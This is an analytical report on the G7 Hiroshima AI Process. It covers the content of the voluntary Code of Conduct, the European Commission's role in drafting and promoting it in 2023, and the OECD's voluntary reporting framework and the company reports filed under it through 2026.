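# The European Commission's DG CONNECT and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

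## The G7 process and what its code asks of AI developers

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's joint work on advanced artificial intelligence. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies in which the European Union also takes part, started it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Its main results, dated 30 October 2023, are eleven Guiding Principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems and a voluntary code of conduct, the Hiroshima Code, which turns each principle into more detailed actions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took part in this work. Its department for digital policy is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, or DG CONNECT.

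### The EU's seat and DG CONNECT

The G7 has no treaty or permanent secretariat and works by consensus, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*. Agreements between its leaders are political commitments, not law. The presidency rotates each calendar year through France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. The presiding country sets the year's priorities, hosts the summit and organises the ministers' meetings. Japan held the presidency in 2023.

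The EU came into the G7 in stages. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The G7*, dates the first summit to November 1975, when six countries met at Rambouillet, outside Paris. Canada joined in 1976 and the President of the European Commission in 1977. Since 2010 the President of the European Council, who chairs the meetings of the EU's national leaders, has also attended. The EU's two representatives for the Évian summit of June 2026 were António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen, according to Press Club Brussels Europe's *President Costa to travel to Évian, France for the G7 summit* (2026). The EU can argue for a text and help write it, but it never holds the presidency, so one of the seven countries always sets the agenda.

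According to its mission statement in the European Commission's *What we do*, DG CONNECT works through funding, legislation and policy initiatives on technologies ranging from 5G and microelectronics to AI. The Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists online platforms, digital markets and AI among the fields in which the department enforces EU rules. Its AI enforcement role came after the Hiroshima texts, since the EU was still negotiating its binding AI Act in October 2023. G7 records tend to list "the EU" or "European Union" as the participant without naming a department, so DG CONNECT's own share of the work is hard to determine from them.

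### Why the leaders acted in May 2023

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request, had by then spread far beyond laboratories. RTÉ, covering the summit, reported that the technology had been met with delight, alarm and lawsuits, with creators accusing developers of scraping their work without permission. That same week, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told US lawmakers that regulating AI was essential. The G7's digital ministers had already met in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April. The Spokesman-Review reported that they adopted a statement promoting "responsible AI" and an action plan for aligning technical standards and risk assessment across countries.

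The leaders gave their own reasons in paragraph 38 of the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). They wrote that international governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace" and that they needed to take stock of generative AI at once. They told their ministers to set up a working group and hold its discussions by the end of the year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation for policy research and standards, would help, as would the Global Partnership on AI, which the leaders wanted to run practical projects. The leaders suggested topics including governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use.

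The leaders sought a common aim but did not promise common rules, accepting in the same paragraph that "approaches and policy instruments" might vary across the G7's members. Every later text repeats this reservation.

By 7 September, the ministers had decided to start with developers. In their statement that day, the G7 (2023) ministers called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", because the technology was improving so fast.

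### The four parts of the framework

On 1 December 2023, the G7 digital ministers met by video and endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded in *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) that the EU took part alongside the seven countries, and that the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI attended as invited organisations. Much of the framework was already public. The ministers had welcomed the risk analysis in September, and the leaders had welcomed the Code in October. In December the ministers added principles for everyone who works with AI and a list of joint projects (G7, 2023).

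The risk analysis is an OECD report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which presents the results of a questionnaire to G7 members as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. Members' main concerns were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The benefits they saw were productivity, innovation, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The report records governments' views and does not measure how likely or severe the harms were. The G7 ministers' summary of the report does not name biological or nuclear weapons, which come first among the risks in the Code.

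The second part, the principles for all AI actors, extends the eleven principles for developers to those who deploy, provide or use advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The ministers conceded that some elements make sense only for developers, and wrote that users of open-source systems are not exempt. Under a new twelfth principle, AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, including their understanding of how advanced AI can worsen risks such as disinformation. They should also share information about emerging risks.

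The Hiroshima Code is the third part. The fourth part, project cooperation, is the loosest. It includes the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, which tests ideas for countering disinformation. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) run it with other partners. The ministers hoped such projects would help evaluate ways of tracing and labelling AI-generated content. They also listed agreements that only some members had signed, such as one between the EU and the United States on AI research.

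In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the framework the first policy package of its kind from the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. That seems fair as a description of the wording, since eight parties with different legal traditions settled on one list of things a careful developer does. How far they agreed on what counts as doing those things has to be judged from the Code's details.

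### Testing before release

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* each have eleven headings, which match almost word for word. The two documents differ in the text beneath those headings.

Under Principle 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release. They should combine internal tests with independent external ones, use methods such as red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave), and fix the problems they find. They should also try to keep datasets, processes and design decisions traceable.

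Action 1 of the Code repeats that paragraph and then goes on for more than a page. Developers should document these measures and keep the technical documentation up to date. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before deployment. And the G7 names seven kinds of risk for testers to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier for non-state groups to develop
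- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with a note that the same skills can serve defence
- risks to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, for example through bias, discrimination or breaches of privacy law
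- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a field of activity or a community

This list is the Code's largest addition. Principle 1 sets the expectation that developers will test their systems, and Action 1 also lists what to test for. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but neither provision defines what is reasonable or specifies a test result that should hold back a release.

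### Monitoring, public reports and incidents

Action 2 covers the period after release. Developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and should record and act on what people report to them. The Code adds to the principle by suggesting bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who disclose weaknesses responsibly.

Public reporting, under Action 3, is the other area where the longer text changes what a developer would do. Principle 3 provides for transparency reports on "all new significant releases", supported by sound documentation and clear enough for users to interpret a system's output. It describes the contents only as "meaningful information", while the Code lists four items: details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks; the system's capacities and significant limitations; an assessment of its effects on matters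 such as bias, privacy and fairness; and the results of red-teaming that tested whether it was fit to leave the development stage. Developers should also keep the reports current. An outsider could check a published report against the four items, but the Code introduces them with "for example", so a developer that omits one has not clearly departed from it. The drafters also did not define a "significant" release.

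Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports with each other and the authorities, along with information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. The Code goes further than the corresponding principle by adding that developers should set up or join bodies that work on shared standards and best practices, and should share relevant information with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no office to receive the report.

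### Governance, security and labelling

Action 5 calls on developers to write down and disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs. The Code also calls on them to update those policies regularly and train staff so that they know their duties.

Action 6, on security, is unusually concrete. Much of it concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them in effect copies the model. Developers should store and handle weights in a secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities, review their defences regularly and run a robust programme to detect insider threats. The principle mentions weights only as one thing developers "may" secure.

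Action 7 covers the identification of AI-generated content. Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or other techniques that reveal its origin. The origin data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer tools that let people check whether a given item came from the developer's system. The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

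### Research, global challenges, standards and data

The remaining actions are less demanding. Action 8 asks developers to research safety, security and trust, and to invest in tools that reduce risk. The research includes subjects such as the protection of children and vulnerable groups, and the risks include environmental and climate impacts. Action 9 asks developers to prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, health and education, and to support digital literacy. Action 10 encourages them to help develop international technical standards and to use them where appropriate.

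The Code is generally stronger than the shorter Principles, but Action 11, on data, personal information and intellectual property, is an exception. Principle 11 includes the sentence "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported". In the Code, transparency is one of several measures that "could" be appropriate, alongside privacy-preserving training techniques and tests to make sure that systems do not leak confidential data. The Code adds an explicit mention of copyright-protected content, but only as something that the G7 encourages developers to safeguard. This offers little to the creators whose complaints formed part of the background in May 2023.

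### What the text leaves open

The Code has no numerical thresholds. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but doesn't define them by computing power, number of users or test scores, so developers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Two companies could each declare in good faith that they follow Action 1, even if one had done months of outside testing and the other a week of internal testing.

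The code has no supervisor and no penalties. Its verbs vary in strength (organisations "commit to" some things, "should" do others and are "encouraged" to do the rest), but because nobody enforces any of them, the difference is one of emphasis. The word "must" occurs once, in a sentence about the human rights obligations of states. Nobody is assigned to judge whether a developer has broken even the firmest provision, which says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety.

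The G7 was aware of the gap and undertook in the Code to develop proposals for monitoring tools, which later led to the OECD's public questionnaire for companies. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, called on developers to commit to the Code and said that both texts would be reviewed as the technology changed. The G7 has been slower to set up institutions. When the digital ministers discussed AI security online in October 2026, a specialist high-level group was still only an option, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

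Finally, each jurisdiction may put the actions into practice in its own way. The G7 ministers had said in September that this could mean legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments, or a mixture. A body that works by consensus probably could not have agreed on anything tighter, since one participant was writing a binding law and others were free to prefer voluntary commitments. The Code's preamble presents the actions as something for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". That wording allowed the EU to back the Code in full and carry on with the AI Act.

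## What the Commission contributed in 2023

The Commission had wanted a stopgap of this kind since the spring. It had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but by late May 2023 the European Parliament and the member states had yet to agree on it. On 31 May, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital and competition policy, was in Luleå, Sweden, for the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where senior American and European officials coordinate policy. She told reporters that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best. Blenkinsop (2023), in *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*, quoted her as calling that "obviously way too late".

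### The promise in Luleå

Vestager promised a draft voluntary code "within the next weeks" and a final version soon afterwards, and tweeted that it could include watermarking and external audits. According to the law firm Covington (2023), the EU and the US would write non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency, present them to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal, and encourage companies to sign up. Officials would ask industry for comments first, according to the Associated Press' *U.S., Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). Vestager also hoped to attract countries outside the G7, such as India and Indonesia. If they joined, the code would reach companies in countries with about a third of the world's population, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023).

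The two sides put much less in writing. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said at the meeting that the Council had "an important role to play in helping establish voluntary codes of conduct". But the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) does not mention a code. Its main new step on generative AI was to give it special emphasis within an existing joint roadmap on evaluation tools and risk management. The two sides wrote that this work "will complement the G7 Hiroshima AI process". Vestager therefore had American support for the idea of a code, but she set the deadline herself.

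Neither side seems to have published a transatlantic draft in the weeks that followed. Work continued in the G7, where Japan set the timetable. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) summarised a Japanese plan to present an interim report to the G7's digital ministers in September. The consultancy expected the report to include a draft code covering companies' basic responsibilities, disclosure and the management of content. The G7 ministers endorsed work on a code in their statement of 7 September.

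The Commission later dated its work on the code from Luleå, saying in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that it had "actively worked with key international partners in the G7" since announcing its intention there. The dates partly support this. When the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process less than two weeks before Luleå, they listed topics for discussion but did not propose a code. Vestager was therefore early in calling for one, more than three months ahead of the ministers' statement. However, this does not show that the Commission was the source of the G7's text. Japan was planning its own code by the summer, and no public document connects the eventual wording to a transatlantic draft.

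### One week to comment

Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, visited Kyoto on 8 and 9 October for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, where she and Japan's Minister Suzuki launched a consultation on the G7 code, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). Foo reported in *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* that Jourová described the code as a bridge until regulation was in place. Vestager had made the same case in May.

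The Commission opened its own survey on 13 October. It asked for comments on the draft Guiding Principles, although the announcement in Kyoto had referred to the code. The G7 planned to build the code on the principles, so respondents could influence the code only indirectly. The European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), the draft's page on the department's website, describes a text that G7 ministers had "agreed" for consultation, so the draft was not the Commission's alone.

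*EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (Moody's, 2023) summarises the three main tasks for respondents. They rated how important each principle was for setting limits on advanced AI worldwide, gave views on how to monitor whether organisations followed the principles, and could point out missing elements or actions. The Commission kept the exercise separate from its legislation, so the principles would not affect the AI Act proposal or the negotiations over it.

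The survey answers were to "inform the EU position in the G7 process" and contribute to the final talks on the principles and the code, according to the announcement reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The EU was one of eight participants in that process. The survey closed on 20 October after one week, which left organisations little time to consult their members. The Commission then had ten days before the leaders' announcement.

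One of the more detailed published responses came from Connected by Data, a group that wants communities to have a say in how organisations use data. Its main request, in Davies's *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, was for an additional principle on involving "diverse affected communities" in the governance and oversight of AI. Developers would use participatory methods to hear from the people their systems affect and make sure the feedback reached the highest levels of decision-making.

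The group also wanted firmer wording in the existing principles:

- public disclosure of incidents after release should be mandatory
- developers should commit to sharing information responsibly, where the draft had them only "work towards" it
- labels that tell people they are dealing with an AI should be the default, with any exceptions spelled out
- developers should have to show that users understand a system's limits before liability for misuse passes to those users

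It also objected to the principle on global challenges, on the grounds that companies might use good works in one field to excuse harm in another. It did not comment on four of the eleven principles, including those on security and data, because the form did not have enough space.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, had a different complaint. It said in *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023) that it had asked for duties that rise with a company's size, so that global developers would face more scrutiny and do a proportionate share of the work of reducing risk. These two responses show that some respondents wanted more demanding principles than the G7 had drafted, though they can't show what respondents as a whole thought.

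### What changed between the draft and the final text

The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* already had eleven principles, in the order that the leaders kept on 30 October. Most of the text beneath the headings also survived. The main changes were these:

| Part of the text | October draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "advanced AI systems" | "the most advanced AI systems" |
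| Unacceptable systems | Names systems that "violate human rights" | Drops that phrase, but still covers substantial risks to human rights |
| Principle 1, testing | Tests should help ensure robustness, safety and security | "Trustworthiness" replaces "robustness" |
| Principle 2, monitoring | Developers monitor "as and when appropriate" | Adds that monitoring should match the level of risk |
| Principle 3, public reports | Reports support transparency | Reports should also increase accountability |
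| Principle 4, sharing information | Covers risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Adds evaluation reports |
| Principle 7, labelling | Origin data should leave out information about the user | Origin data "need not" include it, and the duty applies only where technically feasible |
| Principle 11, data | "Data input controls and audits" | "Data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property" |

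Even the short description in the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) shows the new scope. The change adds only two words, but it probably matters more than that suggests, because a company with a capable but not leading model fell within the draft and could argue that it falls outside the final text.

Principle 11 changed most. Under the draft, organisations would commit to safeguards on personal data, copyright-protected material and other data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The heading in the final version refers to protecting personal data and intellectual property, but the text below it encourages organisations to manage data quality and reduce harmful bias. The final version kept the sentence on transparency of training datasets but dropped the word "audits", five months after Vestager had named external audits as a possible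 part of the code. Principle 1 still included independent external testing.

Of the other edits, those on evaluation reports and accountability made the text slightly stronger, and the qualification about technical feasibility made it weaker. The new wording on origin data removed a small privacy protection, because a developer may now include information about the user.

The result includes neither respondent's main request. The leaders added no principle on affected communities, and the twelfth principle, which ministers adopted in December, dealt with digital literacy. Developers still only "work towards" sharing information. The new wording in Principle 2 ties effort to risk, not to company size.

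In its statement, the Commission said that the survey's results had informed the principles, but it did not give the number of responses or attribute any particular change to the survey. There were other influences in the same weeks. Japan had planned its own consultation of academics, industry and countries outside the G7 for 9 October, and eight participants had to agree on every edit.

### How the EU formed its position

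The Commission does not normally commit the EU on its own to an international text, even one without legal force, which EU records call a non-binding instrument. The member states often authorise or approve such instruments through the Council of the EU, where their governments meet. Much of this work goes through Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, whose Part 1 handles subjects such as telecommunications and AI.

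The Commission informed Coreper about the G7 principles under "any other business" in Part 1, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2023) for 18 to 23 October. The committee "took note" of the information, a formula that records neither approval nor objection. Part 1 met on 18 and 20 October, so the Commission briefed the member states while its survey was still open, or on the day it closed. By contrast, the same record shows that the committee dealt with an authorisation to negotiate a non-binding memorandum on raw materials with Australia as a formal item.

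A few days later, the Council of the European Union gave similar treatment to the communiqué of the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom was about to host at Bletchley Park and the EU intended to endorse. The Council's record for 25 and 27 October lists the endorsement as item 36, the approval of a non-binding instrument, and notes the decision to use the written procedure, in which governments vote without meeting. The vote ended at 17.00 on 30 October, the day the G7 leaders published their texts. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that all delegations were in favour of approving both the negotiations and the endorsement.

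The record for 25 and 27 October has no item on the G7 principles or the code. Its only AI item was a report on the latest round of AI Act negotiations. On this evidence, the member states were aware of the G7 principles but did not formally approve them as they did the summit communiqué. However, the record covers only Part 1 of the committee and would not show a decision made by another route. Neither record gives a reason for the difference.

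The difference matters most for the EU member states outside the G7. France, Germany and Italy are G7 members and represented themselves. The other 24 member states depended on the EU's representatives, and the only sign in these records that they were involved is the Commission's briefing.

### The call for signatures

On 30 October the Commission announced that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was "among those who subscribed" to the G7 leaders' statement. She welcomed the principles and the code as a reflection of EU values and urged developers to "sign and implement" the code without delay. The Commission added that "the first signatories will be announced in the near future".

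This went further than the joint statement, in which the leaders called on organisations to commit to the code but did not mention signatures. The code has no signing procedure. But the Commission's wording matched the plan Vestager had described in May for a text that companies would sign.

No list of signatories seems to have followed. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported on the day itself that none had yet been published. The programme in the Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2024), for an event on the code in Rome on 22 January 2024, set aside more than an hour for statements by AI companies and others but included no signing. The event was an obvious occasion for one, since it took place under the patronage of an Italian government department just after Italy took over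 the G7 presidency.

Companies had still not publicly backed the code a few weeks later. In *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged its eleven points "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement without further specification". CSIS hoped that a substantial number of companies would publicly subscribe by the end of Italy's presidency. The Japanese government had helped fund the work, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the process.

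Later accounts don't list signatories to the code either. The detailed timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from the civil society group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), covers only groups of supporting countries and organisations. A company can belong to a supporters' group without undertaking to follow the eleven actions. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7 had meanwhile asked the OECD to develop a voluntary reporting system as another way for companies to show their support.

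### Commissioners, officials and governments

The commissioners' contributions are the easiest to document because they acted in public. Vestager proposed a code and co-chaired the meeting in Luleå. Jourová launched the consultation with Japan, and von der Leyen gave the EU's backing at leaders' level. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, attended the Luleå meeting and commented on the principles when the survey opened. He is also associated with the "AI Pact", a separate voluntary scheme that is easy to confuse with the code. eco's *Highlights from the Past Week* (2023), written for the internet industry, describes the two as independent of each other.

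DG CONNECT's part is much harder to identify. Its best-documented official in this field is Juha Heikkilä, the department's adviser for artificial intelligence. According to his OECD profile, *Juha Heikkilä*, he develops the international side of the EU's AI strategy and takes part in bilateral and multilateral work. That makes him a plausible participant in the G7 talks, but the profile is undated and does not mention the Hiroshima texts, so it isn't evidence that he negotiated or drafted them. The Commission's announcements of the survey and the final texts credit "the Commission" or "the EU" and name no department.

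Other governments did much of the work to advance the process. Japan planned the timetable and chaired the talks. The programme for the Rome event gives only names and posts for Yoichi Iida, a director at Japan's communications ministry, and Daniela Battisti, Italy's head of delegation in the G7's digital working group. Germany and the United States were in direct contact near the end. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), which relied on unnamed government sources, reported that the G7 agreed on the code while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York. The report does not make clear whether the visit produced the agreement or coincided with it.

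The overlap between the Commission's proposals and the final text is weak evidence that the Commission wrote those parts. Watermarking was on Vestager's list in May and is in the final text, but by then it was a common idea, and any of the eight participants could have proposed it. The Commission claimed only that the EU had "jointly developed" the principles with the other members. The working group's successive drafts might show which delegation removed "audits" from Principle 11 or narrowed the scope to the most advanced systems, but no member appears to have published them.

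## How the OECD reporting framework works and what it has shown

Italy made adoption of the Hiroshima Code a priority of its 2024 G7 presidency, and the G7 asked the OECD for a way to find out how companies were using it.

### Italy's request and the 2024 pilot

The G7's digital ministers committed to monitoring in their Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024. Their working group then called on the OECD to develop suitable mechanisms, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024). The G7 leaders backed the plan in their Apulia communiqué, and in October the ministers met in Cernobbio and resolved to finish the work by the end of the year.

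The G7 used "monitoring" to mean a questionnaire that companies could choose to answer in public. The OECD (2024) expected a common form to make companies' answers easier to compare and to simplify reporting for those that operate in several countries. It drafted the questions with advice from a task force of 17 organisations. According to the OECD, these included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so some of the companies that would be asked to describe their own practices helped shape the questions.

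The OECD piloted the draft reporting framework from 19 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. (The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start.) Participants included developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The pilot tested the form, not the participants' conduct. Participants answered draft questions based on the Code's eleven actions and told the OECD what was wrong with the questions.

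Pilot participants liked the range of subjects, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. But they wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, clarify the instructions, explain key terms and align the form with other voluntary reporting schemes. Some worried about what would happen to sensitive information. The G7 planned to shorten the text, compare it with existing schemes, build an online interface and create a brand for organisations that took part. Italy announced the finished framework on 23 December 2024.

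The revision dealt with only part of this. The final questionnaire still covered vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse in three separate sections, and participants were still asking for a shared glossary a year later.

### How an organisation files a report

An organisation can take part if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US-based Brookings Institution and Center for Democracy & Technology, found that these conditions leave out 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Three of them, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, are EU members. It is unclear whether the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation makes companies in these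 three countries eligible.

Version 1 had 39 questions in seven sections, all listed in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Only one, on the use of incident reports to identify risks, was a yes-or-no question. The others allowed free-text answers of any length. For example, organisations described how they test whether a system is fit to leave development and how they restrict access to model weights.

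On training data, the OECD went slightly further than the Code's optional wording, asking whether organisations provide information about their data sources "as appropriate".

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the whole report under the organisation's name, and the organisation is responsible for keeping confidential material out of it.

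Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire are also listed on a public page under the "HAIP Brand". This page is the closest the Code has come to the list of signatories that the Commission announced in 2023. The OECD says that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the Code.

An organisation that never reports faces no consequences. One that has reported should do so again at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove it from the brand page if it misses that deadline, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. Only the last ground concerns conduct, and the OECD does no routine checks that would reveal a breach. An employee, a journalist or a regulator would probably have to expose it first.

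### The first reports

The OECD launched version 1 of the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. The OECD (2025) asked for the first reports by 15 April. Twelve of the companies filed in April or shortly before, and Amazon filed in October.

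The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first batch of 19 participants, which included some unexpected ones, such as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. By the end of December, the total for the year had reached 25. The OECD's main analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered only 20 reports because it came out in September, before the last five had arrived.

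The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* shows that many organisations reported red-teaming and the use of AI tools in testing. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced evaluations.

Other practices were less developed. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools, and few had adopted them. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mainly disclosed information through contracts. Organisations worked with governments and universities more often than with civil society.

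The OECD analysed what organisations wrote about themselves and did not check whether any system had become safer. It therefore overstated these results when it announced them as evidence that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD, 2025).

The reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that they varied widely and attributed part of this to the unstructured form. Among the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues listed, Microsoft's ran to 60 pages and Anthropic's to 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might find a general policy in one report and the tests of a single product in the other.

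### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency. It had tested the new form with organisations from seven countries.

The seven themes are those of version 1:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
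- content authentication and provenance (ways to show where content came from)
- research and investment
- human and global interests

The format changed more, with several questions now having tick-box answers as well as free text, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can therefore count how many organisations report a practice and read how each applies it. The 2025 summary mostly used words such as "many" and "most" instead of counts.

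The OECD also wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. Under version 1, firms that only used or adapted other companies' models had struggled with questions about training and research, and some had marked whole sections "not applicable". The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. Participants in the first round had asked for most of these changes.

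By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form, according to the OECD (2026). About 20 of them had a published report by the end of November. The others can still be included in the OECD's next full analysis, whose deadline has moved from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

### The 31 reports of 2026

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. French organisations filed nine, having filed none in 2025. Seven reports came from Japan, six from the United States, four from Canada, and one each from Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea. The French reports followed a launch in Paris during France's presidency, which suggests that a host government's attention helps bring in companies.

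Fifteen of the 31 organisations were probably new to the framework. They included the Paris public transport operator RATP, the legal research company Jus Mundi and the advertising company Criteo. The OECD therefore had some success reaching beyond the large model developers. Four more organisations had reports published in November.

The framework was less successful at keeping participants. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again by 30 November 2026, more than 12 months after their last reports. Most of those that did file again had also exceeded the 12-month limit, though the OECD could hardly enforce it while revising the form in spring 2026.

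The most detailed figures so far concern AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy them, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Their uses range from a few internal research agents to features in thousands of product releases. The 26 described their risk management as follows:

| Reported practice | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 |
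| Agents covered in risk management across a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system around the model | 8 |

The last row matters because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can access. A model that is harmless when it can only write text may be dangerous when it can make payments or change files. The eight organisations said they consider an agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other systems as well as the model itself. One of them was a micro-enterprise, which the OECD defines as having fewer than ten staff, so this approach isn't limited to companies with large safety teams. Six organisations that build or deploy agents, however, reported no specific way of identifying the risks.

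### Which leading developers are missing

The OECD's list of reports shows which of the best-known model developers had taken part by 30 November 2026:

| Developer | In the 2024 task force | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No, but pledged |
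| Cohere | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No, but pledged |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta and Mistral AI are the most notable absences, since both advised on the questions in 2024 but neither has published answers, though Mistral AI, a French company, has promised a report. The list also includes no organisation from China. The OECD gives no reasons for any absence, and a company may have good safety practices without filing a report. Still, the gaps limit what can be concluded about the industry from the reports. Companies proud of their practices are presumably more likely to volunteer.

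### How much unverified reports can show

The main objection to the framework is that nobody checks what companies report about themselves. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers in the 2025 reports were general and hard to verify, and that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show how well those programmes worked.

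Some of the largest developers filed some of the vaguest reports, even though they had the staff to say more. They often linked to their published policies without explaining how these worked in practice. These links also make it harder to track a company over time, because it can change the linked page after filing its report.

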